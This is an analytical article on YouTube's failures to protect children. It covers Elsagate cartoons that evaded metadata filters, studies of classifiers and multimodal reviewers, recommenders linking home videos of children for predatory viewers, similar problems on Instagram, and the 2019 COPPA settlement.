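Suppose that getting into children's recommendations is worth $100 to an uploader, a new title, tags and thumbnail cost $1 in total, and new footage costs $300. On Hardt and colleagues' scale, where acceptance is worth 2, those costs are 0.02 and 6. Suppose also that 200 of 1,000 uploads are disturbing, a far higher share than in a real catalog, to make the effect easy to see. The platform tests two possible rules on old uploads. The rule based on metadata correctly classifies 95% of the disturbing uploads and 95% of the others, while the rule based on footage correctly classifies 90% of each.

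| | Metadata rule, old uploads | Metadata rule, once uploaders respond | Footage rule, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable, passed | 760 | 800 | 720 |
| Suitable, blocked | 40 | 0 | 80 |
| Disturbing, blocked | 190 | 0 | 180 |
| Disturbing, passed | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Judged correctly | 95% | 80% | 90% |

An engineer who looked only at the old uploads would choose the metadata rule. But any uploader it blocks can spend $1 on new metadata to gain $100, so before long every disturbing video passes. The footage rule works as well as it did in the test, because nobody spends $300 on new footage to gain $100. Combining the two rules helps only if good metadata can't make up for bad footage. Replacing a torture scene with a gentle one also makes the video better, whereas changing the title only makes it harder to catch.

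Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this for what they call separable costs. In the simplest case, each input has a fixed cost, and changing one input into another costs the difference, or nothing if the new one has a lower cost. The jury can then come close to the best possible result with a single cutoff on that cost, and the rule doesn't depend on anything contestants can change at no cost. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little and the researchers' cost estimates were wrong. For general costs, they show that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient way to do it. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise calls the search for the best rule intractable.

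A stricter rule also burdens honest people. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) gives the example of a jury that wants to accept everyone with a score of at least 50. Because people can raise their scores a little, the jury requires a 52. People with a 50 or 51 deserve to pass, but now have to go to the trouble of raising their scores to 52. Similarly, a stricter rule on YouTube could force a small animator with a good cartoon to do extra work to prove that it isn't a fake.

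Unlike the jury, YouTube kept its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a poor defense, since outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) studies this version of the game, in which contestants see only examples of what the jury accepts and rejects. A studio collects such examples by uploading videos every day. The comparison's bigger weakness is its assumption that footage is expensive. The footage Bridle's friend described was already fairly cheap in 2017, and AI video generation has since made such footage cheaper.

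### YouTube's response

In June 2017, before most of the press coverage, YouTube had said it would remove ads from videos that showed family characters behaving violently or offensively, even as a joke. By November 22 it had removed ads from 3 million videos, and it then strengthened the policy and removed them from another 500,000. In the example, removing ads reduces the $100 gain. If the gain falls below $1, even a new title isn't worth the trouble. But losing the ads doesn't deter a prankster who never wanted the money, and a video without ads can still reach a child.

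The other measures YouTube announced on November 22 dealt with the videos themselves. It had closed more than 50 channels in a week and removed thousands of videos under its rules against endangering children. These rules now applied even when the uploader meant no harm, so YouTube no longer had to determine what someone like Chism intended. It would use machine learning to find suspect videos and pass them to human reviewers. It would also restrict videos with family characters and adult themes to signed-in viewers over 18. This was a sensible way to treat parody, because adults could still watch it and age-restricted videos are automatically excluded from YouTube Kids. However, according to The Week, the restriction applied to videos that users had flagged, so a child might well have seen a video before it was restricted.

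Within days YouTube reported much larger numbers. It told VICE News that in the past week it had closed more than 270 accounts, removed over 150,000 videos, and taken ads off nearly 2 million videos and over 50,000 channels "masquerading as family-friendly content". People have often misread the 150,000. In the 2026 Fortune article, a critic of YouTube uses it as a measure of the Elsagate purge. But *Lewd comments cause YouTube to pull videos of children*, a 2017 news report, describes the 150,000 as videos of children on which viewers had left lewd comments. In *Op-ed*, published in the trade magazine Kidscreen, YouTube gave the same total right after discussing disguised videos, and conceded that a small number had appeared in YouTube Kids. The total probably mixes several problems, so we can't use it to count the disguised cartoons.

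In December YouTube's chief executive, Susan Wojcicki, promised to have more than 10,000 people reviewing content in 2018. Fortune noted that YouTube hadn't said how many reviewers it already had.

The filter kept failing in new ways. Morris (2018), in *YouTube Kids Has Been Promoting Conspiracy-Theory Videos*, reported that innocent searches in the app, such as "moon landing", led to conspiracy videos, which a crackdown on stolen cartoon characters would not have caught. The following month, YouTube announced options for human-picked collections and parent-approved content. An Associated Press photo caption in The Salt Lake Tribune's *Pediatrician exposes suicide tips hidden in videos on YouTube and YouTube Kids* (2019) described these options as an answer to complaints about the filter. The headline suggests that they hadn't solved the problem for families who kept the default.

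### Allowlist or filter

An allowlist keeps a video from children until a person has approved it or its channel, even if it copies a character or uses a popular tag. But people can approve the wrong thing. When Bridle searched for Peppa Pig, nearly all the results on the first page came from the official channel, but one came from an unverified channel that was easy to miss. A parent in a hurry could approve it. Toy Freaks had millions of subscribers and YouTube's verification mark, so it might have looked safe. Approving a whole channel also means trusting videos that its owner hasn't made yet. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's online safety at the London School of Economics, told the BBC that a parent may reasonably expect something called Peppa Pig to be Peppa Pig. An allowlist relies on that parent's judgment unless someone with more time checks the videos.

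People could check enough video for a toddler, even if they can't check all of YouTube. Bridle thought human oversight at YouTube's size "simply impossible", and the upload rate supports this for the whole site. The Week put uploads in 2017 at 400 hours of video a minute, or 576,000 hours a day. Watching it all would take 72,000 people working eight hours a day with no days off. But two people could each watch all of a 500-hour collection in a combined 1,000 hours, or about six months of work for one full-time employee. A child who watched an hour a day would need more than a year to finish the collection, and any number of families could use it. Common Sense Media's *YouTube Kids Channels by Topic* is a list of this sort, drawn from channels that its partner Sensical had reviewed.

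The loss of choice is harder to avoid. theAsianparent quotes advice that turning on search gives a child access to "millions more" videos than the home screen offers. A small collection is likely to leave out new makers, unusual interests and less common languages, though most children would never miss most of the excluded videos. A ten-year-old will also tire of it much sooner than a two-year-old. Livingstone wanted to protect children but didn't want to remove the strange cartoons from YouTube ("I don't think we want to police it for the whole world"), since many were satire or otherwise legitimate speech. An allowlist can protect children without limiting what adults can watch.

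There is therefore a strong case for making an allowlist the default for the youngest viewers. YouTube instead made it an option, and only in YouTube Kids. About one in eight of the two-year-olds in the survey by Woods and colleagues regularly used that app, so the setting could have protected at most that share.

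## A study of how often toddlers were led to disturbing videos

News reports in 2017 showed that disguised cartoons were reaching small children, but not how often. In *Disturbed YouTube for Kids*, Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2020) made the fullest independent measurement at the time. They labeled videos by hand, trained a classifier on the labels, and used it to check the videos a simulated toddler reached by clicking on YouTube's recommendations. In one version of the simulation, 3.5% of sessions reached a video that the classifier flagged. The true figure was probably higher, because the researchers' own checks suggest that the classifier missed most of the disturbing videos.

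### Collecting and labeling the videos

The researchers started from 12,097 "seed" videos. They found 1,074 of them through a Reddit forum where people reported Elsagate videos, by searching YouTube for phrases from the forum and taking videos from channels named there. They found another 2,342 by searching for ordinary cartoons, and the rest were random or popular videos. From each seed, software followed YouTube's top ten recommendations for up to three steps, which added about 845,000 videos.

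The team then picked about 5,000 videos to label by hand. For each video, two of the researchers and one of 76 undergraduates without special training each chose one of four classes. "Toddler" here means a child aged one to five, and the letters are American film ratings, from G (suitable for everyone) to NC-17 (adults only).

| Class | Meaning | Videos | Offline by May 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable | Aimed at toddlers and fit for them (G) | 1,513 | 9.65% |
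| Disturbing | Aimed at toddlers but unfit for them (PG or above) | 929 | 20.5% |
| Restricted | Not aimed at toddlers, and unfit for anyone under 17 (R or NC-17) | 419 | 2.5% |
| Irrelevant | Harmless, but of no interest to toddlers | 1,936 | 2.4% |

The 929 disturbing videos are 19% of the total, but that isn't an estimate of the share on YouTube, because the team deliberately included every seed from the Elsagate searches. The class is also broader than its name suggests, covering injections and children hitting each other as well as sexual hints and horror sounds. Disney's *Frozen* has a PG rating, so a labeler who thought it was aimed at toddlers would have had to call it disturbing.

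The labelers often disagreed. The usual measure of agreement is kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Two people who assigned the four labels at random, in the proportions of the table, would agree on about 31% of videos. Kappa across all the labelers was 0.60, which means a typical pair agreed on roughly 72% of videos. Kappa between the two researchers was 0.69, which means they agreed on about 79%.

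The majority decided each label, so the student's opinion mattered only when the two researchers disagreed. The final labels are therefore mostly the judgment of two people. The team dropped the 4% of videos on which all three labelers disagreed, leaving 4,797. The dropped videos were presumably among the hardest cases, and leaving them out makes any classifier look slightly better.

### How many videos had gone

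On May 10, 2019, the researchers checked which of the labeled videos were still online. They found that 20.5% of the disturbing videos were gone, compared with about a tenth of the suitable ones. These figures include videos deleted by their uploaders as well as those removed by YouTube. If disturbing videos would have disappeared at the same rate as suitable ones without moderation, then moderation accounts for only about 11 of the 20.5 percentage points. YouTube had also age-restricted 6.9% of the disturbing videos that remained.

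The disturbing videos were 942 days old on average, so YouTube had plenty of time to find them. Papadamou and colleagues concluded that its countermeasures were too slow. They may be right, but the sample is somewhat unfair to YouTube because it excludes any video YouTube removed before the researchers collected their data. They give a collection date only for the popular videos, November 2018. If they collected the others at about the same time, the sample leaves out everything YouTube removed in the purge of late 2017 and for a year afterward.

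### What the metadata revealed

The classifier assessed each video without using its footage. One part of the network processed the title and another the tags. A third used an image network, which other researchers had trained on ordinary pictures, to turn the thumbnail into 2,048 numbers. A fourth handled statistics, such as views and likes, and style details, such as the number of swear words or exclamation marks. A final part combined their outputs into a probability for each of the four classes.

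The team trained the network on four-fifths of the labeled videos and tested it on the remaining fifth, then rotated the groups until every video had been used for testing. They repeated this with different inputs.

| Input | Accuracy, four classes |
|---|---|
| Tags | 39.5% |
| None (always answering "irrelevant") | 40.4% |
| Statistics and style | 43.3% |
| Everything except the thumbnail | 45.8% |
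| Title | 45.9% |
| Thumbnail | 63.6% |
| Everything | 64.0% |

Tags alone were worse at identifying disturbing videos than a program that gives the same answer every time, and titles did only slightly better. Among the Elsagate-related videos, 83% of those with "Spiderman" in the title were disturbing, as were 79% of those with "Peppa". But makers of suitable cartoons use the same names, so a filter that blocked every title containing "Peppa" would also block genuine Peppa Pig episodes.

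Nearly all of the network's success came from the thumbnail, which an uploader can replace in a minute. Likes were also unreliable, because disturbing videos had a higher proportion of them than suitable ones. The researchers suspected that someone had been inflating the likes. A recommender that counts likes as a sign of satisfaction would have counted them in the disturbing videos' favor.

An accuracy of 64.0% was too low to be useful, so the researchers merged the four classes into two. Suitable and irrelevant videos became "appropriate", and disturbing and restricted ones became "inappropriate". Accuracy rose to 84.3%, but the task was also easier. Always answering "appropriate" would have scored 71.9%.

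### The simulated toddler

For each search phrase, the software made 100 "random walks" through YouTube. In each walk, it picked one of the top ten search results at random, then one of the videos recommended alongside it, and so on for ten steps. The two-class model checked every video. Some phrases came from the Elsagate forum, with inappropriate words removed to make the searches innocent. Others were for ordinary children's videos, such as "tom and jerry episode".

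At least one flagged video appeared in 3.5% of the walks from the cleaned Elsagate phrases and 1.3% of those from the other phrases. The rate also varied with the subject of the search: it was 3.2% for Elsa and Spider-Man, 2.9% for Peppa Pig, and 1.0% for the "Finger Family" song.

Papadamou and colleagues wrote that toddlers were "likely" to encounter disturbing videos in this way. With a 3.5% chance per session, an encounter is unlikely in any single session, but small children watch often. Over thirty independent sessions, the chance of at least one encounter is about 66%, or about 32% if the chance per session is 1.3%.

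Most of the flagged videos turned up at the first step, which accounted for 2.3 of the 2.9 percentage points for Peppa Pig. It looks as if the disguised videos appeared right beside the real ones because of their titles and tags. This doesn't fit the common picture of a recommender that leads a child from harmless videos to worse and worse ones.

Other research on this point is mixed. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of studies of YouTube's recommendations, describes one study in which steps from safe to unsafe videos were rare, but steps from one unsafe video to another were common. In the Elsagate-related part of Papadamou's collection, about 0.6% of the recommendations beside a video that the classifier had passed led to a flagged one. Beside a flagged video, the share was 3.3%, but the other 97% led to videos that the classifier had passed.

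### What the classifier missed

The researchers checked all 338 videos that the classifier had flagged during the walks and found that 84.6%, or about 286, were disturbing. They also checked 300 of the 176,619 videos it had passed. Only 1.6% of these, or about five, were disturbing, which the researchers took as a good sign. If that rate held for all the passed videos, the classifier missed about 2,800 disturbing ones, roughly ten times as many as it found. The next table extends both checks to all the videos in the walks, a calculation the researchers did not make.

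| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbing | 286 | about 2,800 |
| Not disturbing | 52 | about 173,800 |
| Total | 338 | 176,619 |

Recall in the walks was therefore 286 out of about 3,100, or about 9%.

The sample of 300 contained only five disturbing videos, too few for a precise estimate. The standard 95% confidence interval for the share of disturbing videos among those passed runs from 0.5% to 3.8%, so any figure that depends on this share also has a wide range.

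| | Low | Best estimate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing share of passed videos | 0.5% | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Disturbing videos missed | 1,000 | 2,800 | 6,800 |
| Recall | 23% | 9% | 4% |
| Ten-video walks with a missed video | 5% | 15% | 32% |

Even at the favorable end, the classifier missed three out of four disturbing videos. The last row is calculated as if the missed videos were spread evenly over the walks. If several tended to appear in the same walk, fewer walks would have contained one.

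The 3.5% is therefore the share of sessions in which this classifier found something. A child's risk of meeting a disturbing video was probably higher, perhaps several times higher. It's hard to be more exact, partly because the 300 videos came from all the walks, not just those behind the 3.5%. Labeling errors also add uncertainty, because if whoever checked the 300 wrongly called even one harmless video in a hundred disturbing, about three of the five disturbing videos they found would be mistakes.

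The model's published recall of 89.0%, which may seem to make a recall of 9% impossible, doesn't seem to be its recall for inappropriate videos. If it were, the published precision of 82.1% would imply an accuracy above 90%, not 84.3%. The numbers are almost perfectly consistent if each is an average over the two classes. In that case the model caught more than 99% of the inappropriate videos in the test and wrongly flagged about 22% of the appropriate ones.

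At that rate, it would have produced about 38,000 false flags in the walks, but it flagged only 338 videos there. Either the researchers used a much stricter setting for the walks, or the videos there were very different from the labeled ones. The gap, which they don't explain, makes the low recall easier to believe.

The paper's counts also suggest that the classifier found little beyond its training examples. When the researchers ran it on their whole collection, it flagged 27 of the 10,974 popular videos, the same number that people had already labeled disturbing or restricted. That could be a coincidence. In the Elsagate-related group, it flagged 2,447 of 233,337 videos, which is the basis for the paper's estimate that about 1% were inappropriate. People had already labeled 1,181 videos from that group disturbing or restricted.

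These figures describe the main YouTube site in about 2018. YouTube gave researchers no way to collect videos from YouTube Kids, where an extra filter should have lowered the rate. The main site is still more relevant for most toddlers, if the families surveyed by Woods and colleagues are typical. The random clicking used in the walks is a bigger limitation. A real toddler clicks the brightest picture or lets the next video autoplay, and a real account's history shapes its recommendations, so the true risk could be higher or lower than in the walks. YouTube has also changed its recommender since then, notably by adding its quality principles for children's videos.

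### Detectors that use the footage

The obvious improvement is to analyze the video itself. Papadamou, Papasavva and colleagues (2019) had described a classifier in a first version of their paper. Ishikawa, Bollis and Avila (2019) argued in *Combating the Elsagate Phenomenon* that uploaders could easily fool it because they control the title and thumbnail. Ishikawa and colleagues' detector takes one frame per second, along with the record of movement that compressed video files already contain. It scores the pictures and the movement separately and averages the two scores.

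The researchers trained their networks on videos collected in February 2018 and tested them on videos collected that September. One network, SqueezeNet, scored 96.1% on the older videos but only 62.0% on the new ones, where guessing would score 50%. Another, NASNet, dropped only from 95.3% to 92.6%. Without the second collection, the researchers might well have chosen SqueezeNet.

The 92.6% is less impressive than it looks because the videos were labeled by channel, not one by one. The disturbing examples came from channels that Reddit users had reported, and the safe ones came from official channels such as Disney's and Cartoon Network's. A network could therefore score well by learning to tell expensive animation from cheap animation. The errors suggest that this happened to some extent, because most of them were nursery rhymes and counting songs, which appeared in both groups and differed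 mainly in quality. Such a filter might block a harmless song that was cheaply animated and pass a disturbing one that was skillfully animated.

Later researchers tried to build harder tests. For *Malicious or Benign?* (2023), Khan, Qaisar and colleagues collected videos that resemble educational ones but contain frightening characters, violent movements or disturbing noises. Detectors continued to score highly on easier tests. *TikGuard* (2024) mentions one that was 95.66% accurate on 111,156 cartoon clips, but it classified them only as safe, fantasy violence or sexual nudity, which leaves out much of what can upset a three-year-old.

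### Language models as reviewers

By 2026 many researchers were using multimodal language models, which take pictures and sound transcripts as well as text and can follow a written description of what to look for. In *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a small one, Qwen3-VL-8B, to find videos harmful to teenagers on the Chinese platforms Douyin and Kwai. Its accuracy was 94.3% and its precision was 96.4%. It caught about 92% of the harmful videos and wrongly flagged 3.4% of the harmless ones.

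But half of the videos in that test were harmful. The researchers put the share at 6.11% in the feeds of simulated teenage accounts. At that share, the same error rates would lower precision from 96% to about 64%, so more than a third of flagged videos would be harmless.

Teenagers' videos may also be easier to judge than toddlers'. For Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing*, three specialists in child education labeled 605 AI-generated videos for risks to children aged about three to six. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.75 when it had to name the right broad categories of risk, out of six, and 0.50 when it had to choose among 26 specific risks. (The score, F1, combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.)

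The researchers also built a system in which copies of a small model exchange questions about the video before deciding. This raised the small model's score on the 26 risks from 0.24 to 0.45. The system still missed a disturbing image that flashed by between the 64 frames it sampled. It also wrongly flagged a cartoon pig's stiff walk as abnormal behavior.

In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) used a model to measure what simulated users aged 13 and over see in France, Italy and Sweden, much as Papadamou's team used its classifier. They first compared several models' labels for 300 videos with those of native speakers. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught 52 of 100 harmful videos and wrongly flagged 24 of 190 harmless ones. When it was given only the text, its agreement with people was little better than chance.

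They then corrected their results for these errors, which the toddler study did not do. The correction multiplies the flagged share by precision and divides it by recall. For France, this raised the estimates by half, which put the French 40-year-old accounts ahead of the Italian ones. In Papadamou's walks, the same correction would multiply the share of disturbing videos by about nine.

Newer models are already available and probably do better, but a classifier's score also depends on the labels, and people still disagree about those. Gemini's kappa with the final labels on TikTok was 0.42, while the two native speakers in each country had reached only 0.54 with each other before they discussed their differences. Even with a better model, someone has to decide whether a cartoon injection is disturbing, or whether an ugly but harmless counting song belongs in a toddler's feed. They also have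 to write these decisions down so that the labelers and the classifier can at least apply the same rule.

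## Home videos of children recommended to adults

In 2019 researchers found a problem on YouTube that labelers and classifiers were bound to miss because they check videos one at a time. Most of the videos involved were ordinary home videos of children. The harm came from how the recommender grouped the videos and which adults it showed them to.

### Comments under videos of children

Comments were the first public sign that some viewers had a sexual interest in these videos. In November 2017, The Verge's *YouTube says it will block predatory comment sections on videos of minors* described sexual comments under videos of young children doing things like gymnastics. YouTube promised to turn off comments on any video where it detected predatory behavior.

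On February 17, 2019, video blogger Matt Watson posted a 20-minute video showing that the practice had continued. Commenters were pointing one another to particular moments in innocuous videos. Some exchanged contact details or links to child sexual abuse material, according to MPR News' *YouTube bans comments on videos deemed vulnerable to pedophiles amid ad pullback* (2019). Watson also showed that when a user clicked on one of these videos, YouTube recommended similar ones.

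Nestlé and Epic Games paused their advertising on YouTube, and Disney reportedly did too. YouTube said advertisers had spent less than $8,000 on the videos in question over the previous 60 days (Bergen, De Vynck and Palmeri, 2019, *Disney, Epic Games Pull YouTube Ads After Blogger Makes ‘Pedophilia Ring’ Claim*). So YouTube was earning almost nothing from the videos directly, and removing the ads would have changed little.

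On February 28 YouTube announced that it had turned off comments on tens of millions of videos and would do the same for more videos of young children. It would also turn off comments on videos of older minors if the videos seemed likely to attract predators. This rule was stricter than the one from 2017 because YouTube no longer waited for a predatory comment to appear. Many creators thought it punished the wrong people. Tay Zonday argued on Twitter that YouTube tracked its users closely enough to find the offenders and should go after them instead of the videos.

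Turning off comments made it harder for these viewers to find one another, but it did not change the recommender. It also removed one of the few ways a parent could have learned who was watching.

### What the Harvard researchers found

Jonas Kaiser, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Yasodora Córdova discovered the recommender's part in this by accident while mapping YouTube in Brazil with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. They were mainly interested in politics. Kaiser and Rauchfleisch describe the method in *The implications of venturing down the rabbit hole* (2019). The team started with 451 political, conspiracy-theory and very popular channels, then added the channels that those channels' owners recommended, which brought the list to 1,851. They then followed YouTube's own channel recommendations for five steps, which produced a network of 12,341 channels.

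In a network like this, software can pick out communities, meaning groups of channels with many more links to one another than to the rest. One community included about 50 sexually suggestive channels. The researchers collected the 20 videos that YouTube recommended beside each of those channels' most popular recent videos, looked for communities again, and found three. One consisted of adults, another was mixed and included channels that seemed to belong to teenagers, and the third consisted mostly of channels with videos of small children.

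Most of the children's videos examined had only three or four views, but one, in which the child was wearing very little, had more than 250,000. The New York Times' *On YouTube's Digital Playground, an Open Gate for Pedophiles*, published on June 3, 2019, opens with a similar case. A ten-year-old girl near Rio de Janeiro and her friend uploaded a video of themselves playing in a backyard pool, and it reached 400,000 views. The girl's mother had thought nothing of the video until she saw the view count. YouTube had been recommending it to people who watched other videos of partially clothed children.

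The Times also reported that recommendations beginning with sexual videos of adults tended to move toward younger women and eventually small children. The Week's *YouTube's algorithm reportedly led users from sexual content to videos* quotes the Times's explanation that the system was apparently "learning from users who sought out revealing or suggestive images of children."

The map shows which recommendations YouTube offered, but not how many people followed them. It isn't evidence that ordinary viewers often ended up among these videos. A viewer could reach the sexually suggestive channels from more than half of the channels in the network, but usually only after more than ten steps. The main danger was that YouTube would keep recommending these videos to people who were already watching channels close to them in the network.

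Kaiser and Rauchfleisch thought few if any of the videos they saw broke American law, but some "certainly violated" YouTube's rules. Some channels seemed to have uploaded videos of several different children, which a family would have little reason to do. YouTube maintained that the vast majority of videos featuring minors, including those in the news reports, broke no rules and came from people with innocent motives. Both accounts can be true. Even if the researchers were right, enforcing the rules perfectly would have left many of the videos in place.

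YouTube disputed that its recommender leads viewers toward worse videos. Its head of trust and safety told the Times, in a remark quoted by Jezebel, that it wasn't clear the recommender "takes you in one direction or another." However, Max Fisher, one of the Times reporters, wrote that the links between the children's videos disappeared as soon as the Times told YouTube about them. According to Mediaite's *NY Times Report Finds Youtube's Algorithm May Have Driven Users to Videos*, YouTube first called the timing a coincidence and later conceded there might be a connection.

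Nobody can repeat the study now, because YouTube removed the channel recommendations while the Times was waiting for the company to comment. YouTube said that few people used them. The researchers had decided against an academic paper, partly because it would have taken a year and partly because they didn't want anyone to replicate their search. The public evidence is therefore fairly limited, although the Times questioned and checked the findings before publishing them.

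### How a small group of viewers can link two home videos

Home videos are especially exposed when a recommender matches videos by shared viewers, as YouTube's partly does. An example with invented numbers shows why.

Suppose a site has 10 million viewers, of whom 2,000 seek out videos of children for sexual reasons. Two families who don't know each other each post a home video. Each video gets 300 viewers, of whom 100 are ordinary viewers and 200 are from the group of 2,000. If the people in that group choose independently, each has a one-in-ten chance of watching a given video, so about 20 of them watch both. If each video's 300 viewers were instead a random selection from the whole site, the expected overlap would be 300 × 300 / 10,000,000, or 0.009 people.

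A family vlogger, who films family life for a large audience, has a video with a million viewers, including 200 from the same group.

| Pair of videos | Viewers in common | Expected by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two home videos | 20 | 0.009 | about 2,200 |
| A home video and the vlogger's video | 30 | 30 | 1 |

Recommenders often correct for popularity, since otherwise they would suggest the biggest hits after every video. After that correction, the two home videos look very closely related, while the home video and the vlogger's video look unrelated. A group that makes up 0.02% of viewers created the link between the home videos, because almost nobody else has watched both. The recommender then shows each video to people who watched the other, which brings in more viewers from the group and strengthens the link.

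YouTube has not published enough to confirm this explanation, and it also matches videos by topic. But if the Times was right about what the system had learned, the recommender was working as designed. It had found a real pattern in what some people watch, and a more accurate recommender would have found it sooner. Satisfaction surveys would not have helped, because these viewers would presumably have rated the videos highly. The children in the videos were at risk, and no measure of what viewers do or like accounts for the children's interests.

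### Why checking each video was not enough

YouTube removed more than 800,000 videos for breaking its child safety rules in the first three months of 2019, most of them before they had ten views. It reported this in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families*, posted on the day of the Times article. Removing a bad video that early is normally a success, but a video with so few views barely has an audience yet, so a reviewer can judge only its content.

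The file of the girls' pool video stayed the same as its audience grew from a few friends to 400,000 people. A rule based only on the file must therefore treat the video the same way in both cases. If it allows the video, it does nothing about the strangers watching, and if it blocks the video, it also stops families from sharing harmless videos with one another. Making the classifier more accurate doesn't solve this problem, because only the audience changed.

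In its June statement YouTube partly accepted this. It said it had limited recommendations of tens of millions of videos showing "minors in risky situations", while acknowledging that the videos broke no rules. It also barred younger children from live streaming without an adult. The limit on recommendations was an important change because a video could now be acceptable to host but not to recommend. But the decision still depended on a classifier that examined each video, which could identify a video only if its content showed that it would attract the wrong audience. YouTube didn't say how many such videos the classifier missed.

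### Whether to stop recommending videos of children

The researchers wanted YouTube to go further and turn off recommendations for videos of children. YouTube refused, telling the Times that this would hurt creators who rely on the traffic.

Some creators do rely heavily on recommendations. The Verge's *YouTube won't stop recommending videos with children, despite pedophilia problem* names several family vloggers with millions of subscribers, and many of those The Verge spoke to had felt that losing comments would end their careers. A complete ban on recommending videos with children would also hide useful ones, such as a parent's teaching tips, an example YouTube gave. In a question-and-answer excerpted in Berkman Klein Center's *How YouTube was recommending kids' videos to pedophiles* (2019), Kaiser said that the decision to watch is always the user's, but also that the algorithm makes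 it easier to go down that path.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill to ban video sites from automatically recommending videos of children. In July 2019 he told a Senate hearing that YouTube had refused to act because 70% of its traffic came from recommendations, according to his office's *Senator Hawley Calls Out YouTube for Refusing to Stop Recommending Videos* (2019). He overstated the case, because YouTube had limited some recommendations. The 70% also covers recommendations of every kind of video, so it is weak evidence of how much traffic YouTube would lose if it stopped recommending videos of children.

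The better argument against YouTube is that its reason applies only to people who need an audience. A family that posts a pool video for relatives can send them a link, so it loses nothing if YouTube never recommends the video. YouTube could have turned recommendations off by default for children's home videos and let established family channels apply for an exception. It could already identify many of these videos, because it had just disabled comments on tens of millions of them. This default would have made it harder for new family channels to grow, and the classifier would have missed some videos. But it would have protected the families who had the least to gain from strangers' attention and, if the example is realistic, were the most exposed to this kind of matching.

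Exempting popular channels also has a weakness, because popularity doesn't show that the audience is harmless. A later Wall Street Journal article about a young Instagram influencer, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, reported that many of the people she offered paid subscriptions to, for extra photos and videos, were men. Some of the traffic that creators would lose may therefore come from viewers who are bad for them, or at least for their children.

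### The same pattern on Instagram

On June 7, 2023, The Wall Street Journal published an investigation of Instagram conducted with researchers from Stanford and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing the distribution of illicit sexual content by minors online* describes large networks of accounts, apparently run by minors, that openly advertised sexual material of themselves for sale. Instagram's recommender helped buyers find these accounts. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report of Instagram's Algorithm Facilitating Pedophile Networks* (2023), a letter to Instagram's owner, Meta, when researchers viewed one such account from a test account, Instagram immediately suggested others belonging to sellers and buyers.

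Unlike the Brazilian home videos, these accounts offered illegal content and said so openly. A check on each account should have caught them, but the recommender made the failure worse by connecting accounts that the check had missed. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that the researchers found 405 seller accounts on Instagram and 128 on Twitter. The Senate letter cites Stanford's description of Twitter's recommender as "more conservative", which may partly explain the difference, though the sites differ in many other ways.

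Meta replied that it had set up a task force, taken down 27 pedophile networks, and removed 490,000 accounts in January alone for violating its child safety policies. Two senators called this response "anemic" in *Blackburn & Blumenthal Demand Meta Answer for Instagram’s Failures to Protect Children* (2023). Meta's figures count removals and don't show whether the recommender had stopped connecting the accounts and networks that remained. Five months later, tests by the Journal and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that it was still connecting them, according to an article that To Vima republished. Meta's responsibility for children's safety was later the subject of New Mexico's case against the company.

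A second Journal test, in November 2023, was closer to the YouTube case because it started from lawful accounts. Reporters set up test accounts that followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other child and teenage influencers. Instagram's short-video service, Reels, showed them sexualized videos of children alongside sexual videos of adults, with ads for major brands in between, according to Fox Business' *Instagram’s algorithm delivers toxic video mix to adults who follow children*. According to Deseret News (2023), the reporters had noticed that many of the young influencers' followers were adult men. If Instagram was using what those men watched to predict what new followers would like, a twelve-year-old gymnastics fan might have received some of the same videos.

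Removing the viewing data might not prevent this. In The New York Times' *On Instagram a Jewelry Ad Draws Solicitations for Sex* (2024), Dean Eckles, a former Facebook data scientist now at MIT, explained that Meta's ad tools compare a new image with existing ones and look for users who were interested in those. He saw "huge similarities" between these tools and the recommender. A photo of a child can therefore reach the wrong adults before anyone has looked at it.

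### A rule for the whole list

YouTube's policies already prohibited "aggregating videos of minors in potentially exploitative ways", so a channel that collected other families' pool videos for this audience would have broken the rules. The recommender put together much the same collection, and each video in it could still satisfy the rules for single videos.

Even a carefully written specification leaves this gap if it covers only single outputs. To close it, YouTube would also have needed a rule about lists and audiences, such as a limit on the share of viewers of a child's home video who mostly watch sexual content. Someone would have to choose that limit, and the company would have to keep checking where its recommendations lead. In 2019, three researchers discovered where they led by accident while studying Brazilian politics.

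## The Made for Kids label and the Disney case

Three months after the Times article on home videos, YouTube settled a privacy case by agreeing to have uploaders say whether their videos were for children. The uploader's answer now determines much of how YouTube treats a video, including what plays after it.

### The privacy law behind the label

The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), an American law from 1998, requires some online services to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from children under 13. It covers services aimed at those children and any other service that actually knows it is collecting such information from them. Since 2013, "personal information" has included cookies and other identifiers that advertisers use to recognize a person from one site to the next. The law has no simple test for whether a service is aimed at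 children, so regulators weigh its subject matter, music, characters and language, along with any evidence about who uses it.

YouTube called itself a general-audience site, so it was liable only for what it actually knew. AdExchanger's *The FTC Gets An Earful On COPPA From YouTube Content Creators* points out that this standard gives companies a reason not to look too closely. But YouTube had boasted to toy companies about its young viewers. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), YouTube told Mattel that it was "today's leader in reaching children age 6-11", but told an advertising company that it had no users under 13. On September 4, 2019, Google and YouTube agreed to pay $170 million, with $136 million going to the FTC and $34 million to New York State. They also agreed to build a system for channel owners to identify which of their videos are for children.

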